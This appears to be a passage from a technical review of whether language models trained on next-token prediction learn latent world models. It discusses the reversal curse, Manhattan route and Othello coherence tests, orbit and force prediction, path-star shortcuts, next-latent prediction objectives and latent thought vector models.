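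The derivation from log loss does not rule this out. No training sequence requires the network to predict Hawthorne from *Abyssal Melodies*, so the loss does not constrain that prediction. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the gradient is "myopic" because it depends only on predicting the second item from the first. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. In that model, forward facts fill one block of a weight matrix and reversed facts would need another. Training on forward facts alone leaves the second block at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question scores no higher than the wrong ones.

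Defenders of the latent variable reading can point out that a model predicts what people write, and people may rarely state a fact in reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". These points weaken the evidence from real facts. GPT-4 identified a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but identified the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time, perhaps because few texts introduce a parent first. But these points don't explain the failure on the 200 invented facts, where the training data made the inverse relation explicit. The latent variable reading is easier to defend as an account of in-context learning, because the failure concerns facts stored in the weights, and models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt.

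Changing the training objective reduces the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which has a different training objective, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on both ordinary and reversed text, with similar benefits. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) finds that exposure to both orders largely removes the gap between the two directions, and attributes the problem to left-to-right training rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations.

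But the repaired models don't seem to store a fact and its reverse as one fact either. On invented celebrities, Coda-Forno and colleagues got 86% accuracy from a model that fills in masked words and 45% from Gemma-3 4B trained to restore masked text. Accuracy fell to 0% for both methods if training never masked the name that the reversed question asks for. The activations for a fact and its reverse were also far apart. For the method used with Gemma, a linear classifier could not distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the networks store two entries, though a nonlinear link between them remains possible. If the entries are separate, then separate latents describe these networks fairly, and the shared fact exists only in the data.

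These tests used small models, and large ones have more ways to avoid the problem. Common facts occur in both orders in a large corpus, although Golovneva and colleagues argue that rare facts often don't, even in trillions of tokens. A model that reasons in text could also list candidates, recall each one's facts in the trained direction and choose the one that matches.

### Routes without a map

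Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Each sequence gives an origin and a destination, then compass directions such as "north" or "east". The hidden state is the current intersection and the destination. The street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, determines which turns are possible, and this one latent structure should apply to every route.

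The models almost always predicted a legal turn, but that is weak evidence that they had learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each 1,000 places high. A predictor that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

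They therefore used two stricter tests. In the *compression* test, two different routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the *distinction* test, two routes lead to different states, and the model should allow the continuations that tell them apart. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its turns a probability above 1%. They also added detours by replacing some of the model's chosen turns with random legal ones.

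| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, varied street lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

Without detours, 97% of the first model's routes were true shortest paths. Its poor scores are partly due to its training data. Many legal turns never occur on a shortest path, so even an ideal predictor of these routes would give those turns almost no probability and fail the distinction test. Detours also lead to situations that the training data never covered.

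The random-walk model is a better test because its training data contained all kinds of legal turns. It distinguished different states almost perfectly, but it often treated two routes to the same state as if they led to different ones. The compression score, which measures this failure, is strict because a pair of routes scores zero if a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one and 0.9% after the other. A linear probe recovered the correct intersection from the model's activations 99% of the time, so the model encoded the current intersection but didn't always base its predictions on that alone.

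Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the model's routes and found streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were more than isolated mistakes.

The training data made a similar difference in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on synthetic games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly. Language models from 2023 and 2024 also showed the pattern on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21, and the highest compression score among the eight models was only 0.53.

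### Orbits without forces

A network that has learned a latent structure should also adapt quickly to new tasks that depend on that structure. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the planets' future positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$.

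Given 1% of the true forces for orbits in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. Fitting formulas to its predicted force magnitudes in five samples of simulated systems produced five different laws, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A nearest-neighbour predictor given the true state recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, and the simulated masses varied by a factor of 10,000. But a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the transformer could infer little about it from the positions, while the nearest-neighbour predictor received the masses directly. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including the force at two moments for every test planet in the fine-tuning data. The transformer also failed their test on our solar system,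 where rescaling the forces for each planet removed the problem entirely.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers the best reply. One can predict an orbit without computing force by inferring the planet's ellipse from its past positions and continuing along it, as Kepler did. The ellipse is a latent variable that stays fixed for the whole sequence. The paper first shows that the 2025 network represented distance poorly. The network used one of 7,000 separate tokens for each coordinate, and a linear probe of the token embeddings recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86.

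They then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to keep errors from accumulating. A network given 100 past positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, $R^2$ was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The network with the longer context predicted better.

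The result for force is weaker than it looks. For small time steps $\Delta t$, Newton's law implies

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + F\,\Delta t^2$$

with $F$ as the force per unit of mass. A linear probe can therefore read the force from any layer that holds the last two positions and an accurate forecast. The result for the ellipse is more interesting, because the next position alone does not reveal the ellipse. It suggests that the orbit experiment is not a clear case of prediction without a shared latent. The network may have a latent other than the one the researchers looked for, which is always possible when several latent structures fit the same data. But Liu and colleagues simulated a single fixed solar mass and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so they have not shown that such a network would transfer what it knows to new tasks.

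Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Othello transformer on many small datasets whose random labels depended only on the board. The transformer was worse at separating two different boards when the same moves were legal on both, so it seemed to favour distinctions that matter for the next token. By contrast, earlier belief-state probes showed that a small transformer's activations separated states with identical next-token predictions.

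The Othello network had still learned a good deal about the board during pretraining, even though the board was a poor guide to how it generalised from a few examples. After fine-tuning on games labelled with which colour had more tiles, it identified that colour correctly 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network without pretraining.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a list of 450 positions with the force at ten of them. The models predicted the force poorly at most of the other positions. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, but a solver who tried an inverse-square law would have needed only one of the ten values to calculate the constant.

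### When earlier tokens give away the answer

A network can also fail to learn the right latent even when the loss rewards it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a path-finding task in which several arms extend from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then gives the start and the goal, and the network must write out the route. If the arms are 4–8–2–7, 4–5–10–6 and 4–9–1–3, the route from 4 to 7 is 4, 8, 2, 7.

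The latent variable is the correct arm, which the goal determines. A person can easily find the arm by working backwards from 7. But during training, the network predicts each token from the *true* earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. Once it sees the 8, it can find the 2 by following the only outward connection from 8, and then find the 7 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. Only the first step requires the goal. According to *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), that step gets too little gradient signal because the network can predict everything after it without a plan.

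Two versions of GPT-2 and a recurrent-style network called Mamba all chose the first step at chance level, even with only two arms. With five arms, such a network predicts every later step correctly but has a loss of $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits per route on the first step, where an ideal predictor would have none. The reversal curse is compatible with a minimal training loss, but here training did not reach the minimum, so the result contradicts only the assumption that it does. When the researchers had the networks write the route backwards, the task became trivial, because each node has only one neighbour closer to the start.

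Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure but doubts that teacher forcing fully explains it. A network trained to predict only the first step also failed, even though it had no easy tokens to exploit. The goal alone seems to provide too little supervision. The network might have learned how whole arms fit together from the later tokens, but it learns only to look up connections from them.

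The format of the prompt mattered too. When Frydenlund kept each arm's connections together and put the question before the graph, small transformers still trained with teacher forcing learned the task in all 11 runs for each number of arms from two to five. When the connections were fully shuffled, they failed in every run. So next-token training can find the right latent variable here, but success depends on how much of the graph's structure the prompt preserves.

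### Rewarding a summary of the past

A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it has less need than a recurrent network to compress them into a compact state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that this is why transformers learn shortcuts, and they add a training objective to counteract it.

Let $h_t$ be the output of the network's last layer at position $t$. Alongside the transformer, they train a small network $g$ that predicts the next such vector from the current one and the next token, $\hat h_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1})$. The full loss is

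$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \lambda_1\, d\big(h_{t+1}, \hat h_{t+1}\big) + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid h_{t+1})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid \hat h_{t+1})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary log loss. The second is a distance between the actual and predicted vectors, and the third compares the next-token predictions from the two vectors. Training treats $h_{t+1}$ as a fixed target, which helps prevent the network from minimizing the second term by making all its vectors alike. After training, the transformer runs as usual, without $g$.

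If both kinds of prediction are perfect, $h_t$ contains all the information in the text so far that helps predict the rest. One can then generate the rest without consulting the earlier text, by repeatedly sampling the next token from $h_t$ and computing $h_{t+1}$ with $g$. Teoh and colleagues call such a vector a belief state. Their definition is broader than a posterior over hidden states, since a vector that stored the entire text would also qualify. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a compact summary, so any evidence of compactness has to come from the experiments.

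They repeated the Manhattan experiment with random walks and trained for six passes through the data instead of one. The table also includes Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Two of the methods used eight-step lookahead.

| Training objective | Compression | Effective dimensions of last layer | Valid routes, 75% detours | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
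| Next token | 0.65 | 160 | 85% | 33.1% |
| Next eight tokens | 0.64 | 58 | 95% | 57.3% |
| Next latent, eight steps | 0.71 | 53 | 95% | 57.8% |

The ordinary transformer did better than the one from 2024, which scored 0.50 for compression and 74% with detours, so some of the incoherence seems to have come from too little training. Next-latent prediction improved compression a little further, but multi-token prediction did about as well on the other measures. Next-latent prediction had a clearer advantage with a single step of lookahead, solving 54.2% of the Countdown puzzles compared with 39.2% for multi-token prediction. It was also the only method that solved close to 100% of the path-finding problems with two, five and seven arms.

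In an experiment on short children's stories, a transformer trained with next-latent prediction matched an ordinary transformer at predicting the next token, but linear probes could predict tokens up to 20 positions ahead more accurately from the next-latent model's last layer. The ordinary transformer may still hold that information in earlier layers, or recompute it from the text when it becomes relevant, so the experiment shows only that its last layer summarizes the text less completely.

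### Building the latent in

A more direct approach gives the network an explicit latent variable. *Scalable Language Models with Posterior Inference of Latent Thought Vectors* (Kong, Zhao et al., 2025) describes a transformer decoder that receives latent vectors $z$ at every layer. The prior $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution. For each text, gradient descent fits an approximate posterior over $z$, typically in 16 steps, while the decoder's weights change slowly over many texts. The decoder attends only to the last 256 tokens, so $z$ has to carry information about the rest of the text.

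At the same training computation per token, the medium latent-variable model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) of 10.95, compared with 11.5 for GPT-2 Large. That is a gain of only 0.07 bits per token, but the model has 6.7% as many parameters. A larger version, with 76 million parameters, reached 5.58. The latent vectors $z$ come from the same text that they help to predict, so these comparisons are fair only if the perplexity includes the penalty for moving $z$ away from its prior.

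If ordinary training already produced an equally good latent variable, adding an explicit one should bring little benefit. The gains are therefore some evidence that ordinary transformers of this size miss useful structure. But the explicit model also does much more computation for each text, and its short window creates a need for $z$ that an ordinary transformer with a long context doesn't have. The benefit also depends heavily on how the system infers $z$. When Kong and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with an encoder network, the latent variable collapsed to its prior, as in the variational autoencoders of 2015.

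Mittal and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea for in-context learning. They forced all information from the examples in a prompt through a narrow bottleneck, so that the network had to summarise the task before it saw the question. The bottleneck did extract the right task variable $z$, but the conditional mapping from $z$ and the question to a prediction did not use it robustly. The network generally did no better than an ordinary transformer on unfamiliar data. BayesBench found a similar gap in large language models, some of which identified a user's type but did not fully use it to predict ratings. An ordinary transformer that generalises badly may therefore have already inferred the right latent variable, in which case adding an explicit one would not fix the problem.
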